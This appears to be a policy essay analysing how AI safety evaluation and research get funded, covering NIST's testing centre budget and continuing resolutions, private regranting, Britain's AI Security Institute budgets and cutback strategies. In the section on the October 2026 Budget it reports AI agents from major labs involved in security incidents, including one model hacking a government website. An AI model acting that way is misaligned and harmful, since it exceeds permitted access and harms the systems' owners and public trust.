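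Agencies also face limits on reprogramming, which means moving money from one purpose to another after Congress has approved the budget. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST and the other agencies in the same bill had to send Congress a spending plan within 45 days and get approval from the appropriations committees before cutting any item the committees had listed. They also had to submit any requests to move money by July, so an agency that noticed a new risk in August had missed its chance to request a move for that fiscal year.

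### The American testing centre's budget

For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through CAISI, a centre that has since become CAISSI. Both figures are in the explanatory statement that accompanied the appropriations act. Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies must follow the statement as well as the act.

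The $55 million minimum applies to NIST's AI work as a whole, not to the centre. The wording for the centre is "up to" $10 million, so NIST could have spent nothing on expanding it and still complied. In a letter to House appropriators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) treats the $10 million as part of the $55 million. If that is right and the $10 million is a cap on the centre, NIST had to spend at least $45 million on its other AI work. The letter, which 25 other organisations signed, asked Congress to increase both amounts.

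NIST's own figure for the centre is $11.0 million, and the extra $1 million is hard to explain. The centre may already have had some money, since Congress described the $10 million as being for expansion. The extra could also come from elsewhere in NIST's AI budget, which NIST puts at $56.0 million for 2026, also $1 million above the figure in the statement. Either way, the difference isn't growth, because Congress's figure is the amount allowed for expansion and NIST's is the centre's current size.

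The administration asked for much more in fiscal 2027. The table separates what Congress enacted for 2026 from the administration's request and the House committee's version of the bill (its "markup").

| $ million | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's laboratory programmes | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| AI work within those programmes | 56.0 | 73.0 | not given |
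| The testing centre | 11.0 (NIST's figure) | 28.0 | not given |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Whole research account | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 1,000.0 |

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the centre's requested total as $27 million, not $28.0 million, by adding a $16 million programme increase to the existing $11 million. Gates and Szakal seem to get the higher figure by crediting the centre with the whole $17.0 million rise in the AI budget, which includes about $0.9 million that NIST added to keep up with inflation.

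The centre's increase was the only programme increase in NIST's request. Funding for laboratory work other than AI would fall from $787.9 million to $656.2 million, a cut of 17%. The centre's extra $17.0 million is about an eighth of that $131.7 million cut, so the other programmes would face a large cut even if the centre stayed the same size.

About a third of the $16 million increase would go on pay and benefits for 34 new staff, including five AI evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber work. Most of the rest would go on research contracts, outside services, equipment and utilities. Of the total increase, NIST assigns $11 million to rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million to research on evaluations and publishing the results.

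NIST also forecasts how many testing reports on frontier models the centre would publish with and without the money.

| Fiscal year | Reports with the increase | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 |
| 2029 | 12 | 5 |

These forecasts allow a rough estimate of marginal value. If the extra $11 million for rapid testing produces four more reports in 2027, each will cost $2.75 million. That is about the same as without the increase, when NIST expects four reports from the centre's existing $11 million. By 2029 the extra money would produce seven more reports, at about $1.6 million each. However, NIST made these forecasts in a document asking for the money, and they don't show whether anyone would act on the reports.

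The House markup would give the laboratory programmes $3.8 million less than the administration asked for and add $274.6 million for members' projects. NIST's managers couldn't use the $274.6 million to reverse the laboratory cuts or expand the centre.

Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of the Senate's version much later, on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The summary by the committee's Republican majority, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole. It lists artificial intelligence among the fields the money should support but has no separate figure for AI or the centre. The total is higher than the $854.0 million the administration requested for NIST, which makes deep laboratory cuts less likely but is little evidence about the centre's increase.

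### Money the AI programme didn't spend

A larger budget wouldn't necessarily lead to more testing straight away. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51.0 million for AI but obligated (legally committed) only 75% of it, or $38.2 million. The AI programme had 81 posts that year but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff.

NIST's research account carried $81.0 million over into fiscal 2026. NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million for AI that year, $14.0 million more than Congress had just provided. That extra $14.0 million was about 17% of the carried-over money, although the AI programme had received only 6% of the account's 2025 funding.

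NIST's figures don't show why it underspent. Vacant posts probably contributed, and contracts may have taken longer than expected. The figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the centre may have spent its share faster or more slowly than the rest. Still, the underspending is a reason to doubt that the centre could use an extra $17.0 million within a year.

In its request, NIST assumed that the 34 new posts would be empty for a quarter of the first year, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. If nobody could start until halfway through the year, the figure would be at most 17.

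### What the continuing resolution allows

When Congress hasn't passed a full budget by October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies funded largely at last year's rate. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the current one on 2 September 2026. It runs until 11 December unless Congress passes the relevant full-year funding act first.

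Congressional Record (2026) has the text that the House took up the day before. Four of its provisions matter most to the centre:

- Section 101 pays for continuing projects at the 2026 rate, under the conditions of the 2026 acts.
- Section 104 bans agencies from using this money to "initiate or resume" any project or activity that had no funds or authority in fiscal 2026. Such a project is known as a new start.
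- Section 110 tells agencies to take only "the most limited funding action" needed to keep work going.
- Section 112 lets agencies spend faster if they would otherwise have to send staff home without pay, but only after they have cut or delayed other administrative costs.

The ban on new starts doesn't close the centre or stop it testing new models, because the centre had money for testing in 2026. It is less clear whether the centre could begin testing for a risk it had never studied, because Section 104 doesn't define a project or activity. The matching rule for the Defense Department is much stricter, because it names subprojects and parts of programmes. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Congress meant to give civilian agencies more freedom.

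A definition in another bill supports the looser reading. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* defines a "program, project, and activity" as any item with its own dollar amount in a spending act or the reports that accompany it. The 2026 statement gives the centre's AI work its own figure, so by that definition the work would be a single item, and a new test within it wouldn't be a new start. But the definition covers health, labour and education agencies under a different budget law, so NIST's lawyers could disagree.

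| What the centre might want to do | Position under the resolution |
|---|---|
| Test a newly released model | Allowed at the 2026 spending rate |
| Add a test for a new risk to its existing work | Probably allowed, depending on what counts as a new activity |
| Replace a tester who leaves | Allowed within the same rate |
| Fill all 34 requested posts | No extra money for them |
| Start a programme that had no funds or authority in 2026 | Banned |
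| Restart a programme that had no funds or authority in 2026 | Banned |

The restriction in the last row could be a problem for monitoring. If an agency dropped a separately funded series of measurements for a whole fiscal year, it couldn't restart the series with money from the next year's continuing resolution. The gap would last at least until Congress passed a full budget.

For the centre, the spending rate matters more than the ban. At an even rate, it would have about $2.2 million for the 72 days the resolution covers, compared with $5.5 million if Congress had already approved the request. NIST's laboratories as a whole would have about $22.6 million more than under the request, because last year's rate is higher than the requested one. The resolution therefore protects NIST's established programmes from a cut but delays the centre's expansion.

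NIST may still not want to spend at the full rate, because under section 107 all spending under the resolution counts against the eventual full-year budget. If the laboratories spent at the 2026 rate until 31 March and Congress then passed the House's $725.4 million, they would have used about $421 million. That would leave $305 million for the second half of the year, 28% less than they spent in the first. A careful manager would spend less from October, so even programmes that the resolution protects may shrink before Congress passes the full-year budget.

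Congress can add exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies. *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, a guide by Senate Appropriations Committee staff, lists several for the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. They cover preparations for the 2030 census, the launch schedule for weather satellites and money for broadband networks. None is for NIST, although its budget request had described "rapidly expanding demands" on the centre.

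By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Democrats had just won control of the Congress that meets in January. Senator Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate's spending committee, wanted a short extension into January, which would give the new majority more say.

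Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), dated 3 December, reports that the White House budget office had sent Congress a list of exceptions for a longer resolution, lasting until 31 March. The additions it describes are mainly for defence and NASA's Moon programme. The list is a request, so Congress could choose another date or finish some of the bills.

An extension to 31 March would keep the centre at its old rate for half the year. If Congress then approved the full $28.0 million, the centre would have about $22.5 million left for the remaining six months and would have to spend four times as fast as before to use it all. Given what happened in 2025, much of that money would probably carry over into the next year.

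### For and against legal limits

The best reason to set a minimum is that it stops others, such as an agency head who wants to fund a more fashionable project, from taking a programme's money. Long-running measurements are especially vulnerable because the harm from cutting them may not show for years. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, praised the limits in the 2026 bills for protecting money in this way. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* quotes the group's government affairs director, Gil Ruiz, on the "meaningful guardrails" that help to keep money for its intended purpose.

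Limits also let elected legislators decide what public money is for. For 2026, the administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee reports that Congress rejected the cut. Without binding instructions, an agency could accept the money and still make the cut.

Legislators doubt that the present limits are strong enough to prevent this. Akin expects Murray and Representative Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House committee, to insist on restrictions on "pocket rescissions". In a pocket rescission, a president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the year that it expires before Congress responds. A minimum funding level does little to protect a programme if the executive can delay spending until the money expires.

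The main argument against limits is that they slow the response to a new risk. In June 2026, while Congress was still working on the 2027 budget, Gates and Szakal were describing the process for NIST's 2028 request. That money would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest, more than 15 months later, and later if Congress passed another continuing resolution. The frontier time horizon could double three times in 15 months if METR's trend continued. An agency free to move even a small part of its budget could pay for a pilot in the meantime.

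Caps are harder to justify than minimums. A cap can stop a new team from growing before it has shown results, and can protect other teams from losing money to it. That was a reasonable precaution for a small centre in 2026. But the administration wants the centre to grow in 2027, and NIST would find it hard to begin that growth within the 2026 limits. Congress could have set a minimum for NIST's other AI research and left the centre uncapped, which would have protected the other research while allowing the centre some growth.

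Some designs keep most of the protection with less delay. A legislature could let an agency move a small percentage of its budget by giving notice instead of waiting for approval. It could also set minimums as a share of the budget, so that they fall when the budget is cut and leave money for new work. A minimum with an end date would make legislators decide periodically whether a programme still needed protection. All of these designs give officials more freedom, so they suit a legislature that trusts its agencies, but Congress is currently trying to tighten its control.

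### Limits that private funders set

Private donors can impose similar limits. Mercor restricted where its money could go, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund held separate rounds for new areas. These limits are easier to change than an act of Congress because a single donor can quickly agree to lift a restriction.

A cap on overheads limits how much of a grant can pay for shared costs such as rent, accounting and security. For example, a foundation might give an evaluator $1 million and allow 10% for overheads, leaving $900,000 for the project. If the evaluator's real overheads are 25% of project costs, it needs $225,000, but the grant covers only $100,000. It has to find the other $125,000 from unrestricted money, which a new organisation may not have. The cap can also discourage spending on secure test systems if the funder counts them as overheads.

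Another possible limit is a cap on the funder's share of a recipient's budget. It keeps the recipient from depending on one source, which is a real danger when one funder provides over half of the private money in the field. If the funder will pay at most a share s of the budget and other donors give O, its largest possible grant is:

sO/(1 − s)

If a funder caps its grants at one-third of a recipient's budget and other donors give $2 million, it can give at most $1 million. If the other donors cut their support to $1.5 million, the funder's maximum falls by $250,000, to $750,000. A recipient that was receiving the maximum therefore loses $750,000 in total because of a $500,000 cut. A group working on a new problem often has no other donors, so the funder can't give it anything unless new groups are exempt from the cap for their first few years.

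## How new problems get their first money

People who notice a new risk often have no results to show, no other donors and no organisation that could receive a grant. Their first money usually comes from an open call for proposals, an individual with a small sum to give away, money a funder has held in reserve, or a government budget.

### Open calls

In an open call, a funder announces what it wants to pay for and anyone may apply. The funder's staff write the list of topics, so they normally have to notice a problem before the call can fund it, and they or their reviewers choose the winners. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research offered about $40 million across 21 areas, or about $1.9 million each if split evenly. A search found no list of the resulting grants, so it is unclear whether the newer areas attracted good proposals or whether most of the money went to areas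 that already had plenty of researchers.

According to an AI-written summary of *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving's later call on AI governance, applicants had until 25 January 2026 to send a short form that should take less than an hour. They could usually expect a reply within three weeks. Grants typically ranged from $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with a chance of renewal.

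The short form saves applicants a lot of work. Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 people apply and a full proposal takes 40 hours to write. Applicants would spend 16,000 hours if they all had to write one. The total falls to 2,800 hours if they each fill in a one-hour form first and the funder invites 60 of them to write full proposals.

The funder replies to the form within three weeks, but it still has to review a full proposal before it pays anyone. Joint calls can be slower because several funders have to agree. The joint call on interacting agents had produced no awards more than two months after it closed.

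An open call can miss a new problem because nobody listed it. The governance call reduced this risk by also inviting "other impactful projects", but an applicant with an unusual idea still had to guess whether it would fit. Coefficient Giving gave limited feedback because it expected so many applications, so a rejected applicant couldn't easily tell whether the funder doubted the problem, the plan or the person.

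Grant size is another difficulty, because someone who wants to find out whether a risk is real may need only a few months' salary, far less than $200,000. A call for proposals also reaches only people who think of themselves as applicants. In 2023 Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, had ideas for experiments and good contacts at AI companies, but he wasn't sure he should ask for support. Manifund reports that Joel Becker, who had a small budget to give away, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time.

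### Regranting

Becker was a regrantor. Manifund gives each regrantor a sum to award on their own judgement. Regrantors can learn of a problem through friends, colleagues or their own research, and can approach someone who hasn't applied. Manifund handles the payment and describes the process as fast and low-friction, but doesn't say how many days it typically takes.

In 2025 Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, about $154,000 each. With the same amount in 2026, Manifund would give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each initially, and more to those who found exciting grants. It hopes to raise $5 million, which would fund 15 starting budgets of $200,000 and 20 of $50,000, leaving $1 million. Donors also contribute 5% towards Manifund's own costs.

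Manifund's main argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible if each regrantor knows of one or two excellent projects that no foundation has seen. It is much less plausible for a regrantor's fifth or sixth choice, so the argument supports many small budgets better than a few large ones.

Some of the early grants went to problems that were then new. Long later founded Eleos AI, which ran welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, testing whether the model might have interests that matter morally. Neuronpedia received its first outside money from a $2,500 grant, and DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools for studying the inside of AI models. Another $190,000 paid consultants to help write 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, which became a standard benchmark for research on making models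 forget such knowledge.

Regranting has risks that an open call avoids. Regrantors find projects through people they know, so they may never meet applicants outside those circles. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and it now wants such people to fund part of their own regranting budgets. They often know the research very well, but they may be reluctant to fund work that would embarrass their employer. Regrants are also too small to sustain a team, so a successful project soon needs a larger funder.

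### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

Manifund's most striking example is Timaeus, an AI safety research group that got its initial funding of $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if its grant had bought shares in a start-up, the stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting since the programme began.

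If the Timaeus grant alone had produced $7.6 million of value, the programme would have repaid its cost even if every other grant had achieved nothing, as long as none did serious harm. So for a claim about the past, it matters less than it seems that Manifund singled out this grant after the results were known.

The $7.6 million, about 4.7% of the $160 million, is a problem because it is only what another funder has agreed to spend on research that could still fail. Coefficient Giving would presumably have found another use for the money, so the benefit of moving it to Resolution is only the extra good it does there compared with its next-best use. If Resolution does 20% more good per dollar, the gain is worth about $1.5 million. For the gain to match the $5.2 million, Resolution would have to do 68% more good per dollar.

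Manifund could reply that good projects are scarcer than money, so without Resolution some of the $160 million might have sat unspent for years. That would raise the value of getting a good research group started. But Manifund also has to assume that Timaeus wouldn't have found another first donor. Even if the full $7.6 million counted, an even chance of another donor would halve Manifund's credit to $3.8 million, less than the programme cost.

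Choosing a successful grant as the example matters much more when donors use its story to predict future results. In an invented example, a programme makes 50 equal grants, and each either grows 53-fold or achieves nothing.

| Chance that a grant succeeds | Average return per dollar | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.53 | 39% |
| 2% | $1.06 | 64% |
| 4% | $2.12 | 87% |

A programme that on average wastes almost half its money would still have about a 40% chance of producing a success big enough to cover its costs. Programmes that got lucky would then have a persuasive story to tell when they next asked for funding.

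Timaeus and the other examples in Manifund's appeal together received about $741,000, or 14% of the programme's spending. Manifund asked an AI model, Claude, to rank all the grants in hindsight and used most of its top choices as examples. A fairer test would be to ask outside researchers what every grant from 2023 produced and whether each recipient would have found money elsewhere. Manifund publishes all its grants, so someone could do this. There is decent evidence that small early grants helped several useful projects, but not much about the return on the programme as a whole.

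### Money held back for surprises

Funders can also prepare for new problems by leaving some money unassigned at the start of the year. Any staff member might notice a new risk, and one manager could approve a grant within days if the rules allowed it. Coefficient Giving came close to this when it made a $10 million grant in 12 days.

The right size for such a reserve depends on what happens to money that nobody needs. Suppose a pound produces e units of good in established work, s units if it meets a surprise, and w units if it is left over at the end of the year. Holding back another pound is worthwhile if the chance that a surprise will need it is greater than:

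(e − w)/(s − w)

In an invented example, e is 2 and s is 6. If the funder must rush to spend leftover money before the year ends, w might be only 1, and the chance would have to be above 20%. If the funder can save the money for next year with very little loss, w might be 1.9, and the chance would only have to be above about 2.4%.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a surprise that needs £2 million, a 15% chance of one that needs £5 million, and otherwise no surprise. The funder has a 45% chance of needing the first £2 million and a 15% chance of needing the next £3 million. It should therefore hold £2 million if it can't carry money over and £5 million if it can. This is why a foundation can afford a much larger reserve than a government agency with the same budget.

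Britain's science and technology department plans to move some research money between financial years, reuse money that programmes fail to spend, and take money from projects that are not delivering (DSIT, 2025). This helps, but the money becomes available when an old project is late or disappointing, which may not be when a new risk appears. The department has also said it will look for chances to increase the budget of ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, if new opportunities arise. That gives ARIA a reason to propose good ideas during the year, although the department has not set aside a sum for them.

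Reserves are easy to lose because an unspent £5 million looks like spare money to anyone who needs to make a cut, and managers of existing programmes can nearly always describe an overspend as an emergency. A funder can protect the reserve by writing down what counts as a surprise, such as a risk that had no budget line when the year began. It can also release a quarter of the reserve to ordinary applicants every three months if no surprise has come up. Gradual release avoids a rush to spend at the end of the year but leaves less for a surprise in the final quarter.

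### The British institute's budget before October 2026

A government without a suitable reserve has to find new money in its budget, where the new problem competes with hospitals, defence and all other spending. Ministers decide, often after advice from officials or alarm about a recent incident. The British government's choices in 2025 and 2026 show how differently an established programme and a new one can fare.

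In April 2025, DSIT (2025) allotted the AI Security Institute (AISI) £66 million for the financial year ending in March 2026. The government's Spending Review that June set budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan would go to the institute. DSIT later divided the £240 million into £60 million a year for four years and described it as enough "to maintain current operations".

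In cash, the budget would fall by 9% in the first year and then stay level, so inflation would reduce what it could buy every year after that. The table shows the planned budgets in 2025/26 prices, assuming steady inflation of 2% or 3%.

| Financial year | Planned cash | Value at 2% inflation | Value at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66M | £66.0M | £66.0M |
| 2026/27 | £60M | £58.8M | £58.3M |
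| 2027/28 | £60M | £57.7M | £56.6M |
| 2028/29 | £60M | £56.5M | £54.9M |
| 2029/30 | £60M | £55.4M | £53.3M |

By 2029/30 the institute would have 16% less in real terms at 2% inflation and 19% less at 3%. To keep its 2025/26 spending power throughout, it would have needed about £37 million more over the four years at 2% inflation, or £44 million more at 3%. The cost of testing each new frontier model has risen much faster than general prices, so "current operations" would probably have had to shrink by more than these percentages.

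The same plans increased government research funding elsewhere. The budget of UKRI, the main public research funder, would be 13% higher in cash terms in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, and ARIA's would more than double. The institute had a secure four-year budget, but it had no obvious way to pay for work on a risk it noticed in the second year unless it stopped doing something else.

### What the October 2026 Budget added

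This changed after a series of incidents with AI agents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, and that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health statistics website. The hack came to light in September. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital affairs would work out how to contain such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By the Budget on 28 October, the government had money for a new unit to do this work.

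| Item | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120M | HM Treasury |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100M | HM Treasury |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65M | HM Treasury |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40M | Professional Security |

The first three figures appear in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget. The lab and the £65 million make up the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The fourth figure is less well documented. Professional Security (2026), a trade magazine, attributes it to the Budget and says the unit will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), published after Budget day, repeats the £165 million and £120 million figures.

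The Treasury's announcement gives no years for any of these sums, although the Treasury does say that £23 million for another new body, the AI Economics Institute, covers the next three years. If AISI's £120 million also covers three years, from 2027/28, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Even after 2% annual inflation, its budget in 2029/30 would be worth 40% more than in 2025/26. If the money covers only two years, the budget will double to £120 million a year and then fall back to £60 million in 2029/30, just after the institute has hired people to use the extra money.

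It is also uncertain how much of this money is new. The Treasury calls the £120 million "additional", which means the institute will have more than it would otherwise have had. But DSIT could have moved the money from another research programme, so neither the department nor the government as a whole is necessarily spending more. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade body techUK, describes the AI security and cyber funding as "new money" and contrasts it with quantum computing money that the government had repackaged. techUK had asked for a larger AISI budget, so it had reason to welcome the increase, but its description carries some weight because it was willing to point out repackaging elsewhere.

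The Treasury expects AISI to spend the £120 million on testing, research and technical standards, which it already works on. So the largest single item strengthens an established programme, and the other £205 million goes to the biosecurity initiative and the agent unit. Some of that £205 million falls outside AI safety in the usual sense. According to a copy of the government's announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. This work would help against a natural epidemic as well as an attack that AI made easier.

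The agent unit is the clearest example of a new problem getting its first money. The government went from a public plan to a sum of money in 16 days, but the problem had been visible for longer, and the unit still has to hire people before it can respond to anything. Public money can arrive quickly after a frightening event, but a risk that has not yet caused one is much less likely to get a minister's attention, even if the testers are already worried.

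### New bodies or new priorities

The government set up separate organisations to handle agent incidents and biological defence, rather than giving AISI a larger budget to do both. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees this as part of a wider strategy of creating institutions outside existing departments to deal with different aspects of AI.

One advantage of giving new work to a separate unit with its own money is that routine testing is easier to keep on schedule. If AISI had to respond to emergencies, its managers would be tempted to take staff off testing whenever an agent broke into a system, because a slow response to an attack is much more likely to make the news than a delayed test.

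The jobs also need different people. A model tester can spend weeks planning an experiment, but an incident team has to work out what happened while an agent may still be running. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that the government is concerned such incidents could unfold faster, and have a wider impact, than existing emergency arrangements can handle. techUK similarly argues that the biosecurity lab needs specialists. The lab will be an independent non-profit, which the government hopes will help it recruit from industry and universities and move quickly.

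A separate unit costs more to run because it needs its own director, accounts, recruitment and secure computers. Suppose the agent unit receives its £40 million over four years, or £10 million a year. To use invented figures, these overheads might be £2 million a year for a separate unit but add only £500,000 inside AISI. The separate unit would then have £8 million a year for its work instead of £9.5 million, and would have to get about 19% more done with each pound to achieve as much. It might manage this if specialists would refuse to join AISI, or if AISI would be slow to let them act.

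The supply of experienced people is harder to increase than the budget. If the agent unit hires ten of AISI's best testers, Britain has the same number of experts as before, and AISI has ten vacancies. Separate bodies may also bid against each other for the same candidates. Some joint posts or temporary transfers would reduce the problem, but they would also weaken the protection for routine testing.

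New bodies also become ongoing funding commitments. If the lab and the agent unit both spend their first money over four years, together they will cost £35 million a year, more than half of AISI's original £60 million. By the fourth year they will have staff, partners and probably some useful results. A future minister will then have to break up working teams or find another £35 million a year, which would leave that much less for the next new problem.

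AISI has already used another way to enter a new area. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems behave as people intend. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £15 million, and it has grown considerably since. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Amazon's cloud business. AISI could use its existing staff and reputation, and it can shrink the fund as grants end without closing an organisation. This approach works well for research but would work badly for an incident team, which has to be ready at any hour.

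A simple rule would be to create a new body only when the work needs to continue for years and would clash with an existing body's daily work. The agent unit probably meets both conditions. The case for a separate biosecurity lab rests more on its specialist staff and its freedom to raise outside money, since the government intends to seek philanthropic support for it. Donations would make the lab less dependent on the Treasury, but some could come from donors who would otherwise have funded other biosecurity work.

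### What model credits can and can't buy

OpenAI will provide the lab with £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. A model credit is a prepaid right to use a company's AI models. With the government's £100 million, the total could reach £300 million, but only the government's money could pay salaries.

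Credits could still be very useful. The lab could have AI agents go through large collections of genetic data, read thousands of papers, or compare many possible vaccine designs before it chooses which to make. It could repeat an analysis with models from two companies and investigate where the results differ. But someone has to set up the work and check it, and a promising vaccine still needs a laboratory and clinical trials.

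Credits are worth their face value only if they replace something the lab would have bought. In an invented example, the lab receives £200 million of credits and would otherwise have spent £15 million of its own cash on AI models. The first £15 million of credits frees that cash for staff. The other £185 million pays for uses that the lab wouldn't have chosen at full price. If those uses are worth an average of 20p in the pound, the credits are worth £52 million to the lab, about a quarter of their face value. The credits may also cost the companies providing them much less than £200 million, because the price of using a model normally includes more than the cost of running it.

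The amount is large for a new organisation. If the lab employed 100 researchers and used all the credits over four years, each would have to use £500,000 worth a year. That is possible with agents running day and night, but the lab might invent work to avoid wasting a gift. It would do better to decide first what it needs and leave some of the credits unused.

A more serious worry is that the lab will come to depend on companies the government is supposed to watch. OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in the incidents that led to the October package. Once a lab has built its software and trained its staff around a company's models, losing access would set its work back by months. Officials might then hesitate to criticise the company or support a strict rule, even if the company never threatened them. There are also personal links between government and the companies. Reid notes that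 Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

Separating the lab from AISI helps here, because the organisation that takes the credits won't be the one that tests the companies' models before release. But the separation is incomplete, because AISI's Alignment Project has received support from both Anthropic and OpenAI and, whoever pays its staff, AISI needs access to the companies' models to do its main job.

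That access can disappear for reasons unrelated to British policy. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models. By 12 October AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. American companies also supply the lab's credits, so a similar order could leave it with £200 million in pledges it couldn't use.

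The lab has some protection because it will have two main suppliers and research partnerships with Google DeepMind and a British company, Basecamp Research. It could add more by regularly testing its software on models it can download and run itself. The government could also publish the terms of the gifts, including when the credits expire and whether a company may withdraw them. Most importantly, the lab should keep enough cash to buy model access for its essential work. On the invented figures above, that would be the £15 million it would have spent anyway, so it shouldn't commit all of that money to permanent salaries as soon as the credits arrive.

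## What is cut when a budget shrinks

The British government could start an agent unit and a biosecurity lab without closing anything because it was adding money. A funder with less money than last year has to cut someone's funding, and the cut that is easiest to make this year may also be the hardest to reverse.

### Five ways to cut

Managers have roughly five options, and most real cuts combine several of them.

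| Response | What it saves | How soon | Damage that appears later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts everywhere | The same percentage of every budget | Within the year, if contracts allow | Small teams become too small to work |
| Protecting core work | A large share of everything outside the core | Within the year, if contracts allow | Nothing is ready to replace core work when it goes out of date |
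| Stopping new awards | The first instalments of grants not yet made | At once | Newcomers give up and leave the field |
| Leaving whole areas | Eventually, the area's entire cost | Over the remaining life of its grants | Experts scatter, and coming back means starting again |
| Leaving posts unfilled | The pay of whoever leaves | Gradually | Gaps open in places nobody chose |

Equal cuts are popular because staff tend to see them as fair. Columbia Business School's *Budget Cuts Fallacy* argues that they make little economic sense, especially where managers can easily measure what each unit contributes. An equal percentage cut can also affect teams very differently, because some costs can't shrink. In an invented example, two teams each lose 10% of their budgets. Fixed costs such as rent and secure computers take up 10% of the larger team's budget, so its spending on people and tests falls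 by 11%. They take up 60% of the budget of the smaller team, which is new, so the same spending there falls by 25%.

If a funder protects core work that makes up 80% of its spending, a 10% budget cut takes half of everything else. That may be reasonable for a year or two. But AI tests can stop being useful within months, and the people developing their replacements often work outside the core. A funder that protects its current tests by cutting that work may end up with a well-funded programme whose tests no longer measure much.

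Stopping new awards is the quickest option because it breaks no promises. With four-year grants, a complete stop would save a quarter of the budget in the first year, so a 10% budget cut taken from new awards removes 40% of the money for them. The people affected have no contract and may never have met the funder, so few complain. Some take other jobs, and the funder has fewer pilots to choose from when its budget recovers.

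Leaving an area saves more in the end but takes much longer. Suppose an area costs £6 million a year in four-year grants with evenly spaced end dates. The funder honours every grant and gives each recipient an exit grant worth half a year's funding when its grant ends.

| Year after the decision | Owed on existing grants | Exit grants | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4.5M | £0.75M | £0.75M |
| 2 | £3M | £0.75M | £2.25M |
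| 3 | £1.5M | £0.75M | £3.75M |
| 4 | £0 | £0.75M | £5.25M |
| 5 | £0 | £0 | £6M |

A funder that needs £5 million next year can't get it this way, unless it breaks its agreements.

Leaving posts unfilled also saves money slowly. If a tenth of the staff leave at an even rate over a year, they are gone for half the year on average, so the first-year saving is about 5% of the pay bill. The vacancies occur at random. If each member of a three-person specialist team has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the team has a 47% chance of losing someone within two years.

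### What research on cutbacks found

Charles Levine, an American scholar of public administration, set out many of these trade-offs in "Organizational Decline and Cutback Management" (1978) and "More on Cutback Management" (1979). He wrote that managers must decide whether to resist a cut or plan for it, whether to make one deep cut or several small ones, and whether to spread cuts across the organisation or target them. Spreading cuts is easier to defend as fair, while targeting them keeps more of the organisation's most useful work.

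Levine thought hiring freezes were convenient in the short run, because nobody loses a job, but a poor way to shrink. Managers lose control over which posts are cut, and the organisation can end up without essential skills. He also warned that the most talented people tend to leave a shrinking organisation, because they can most easily find other jobs. Government testing teams are particularly at risk because AI companies want to hire the same people.

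Two of his other warnings matter for safety funders. An organisation can't shrink neatly by reversing the steps that built it, because its parts have come to depend on one another. Organisations also often lose their analysts during a decline, when they most need them. A foundation that cuts its grant reviewers to protect its grants will have fewer people to judge which grants to keep.

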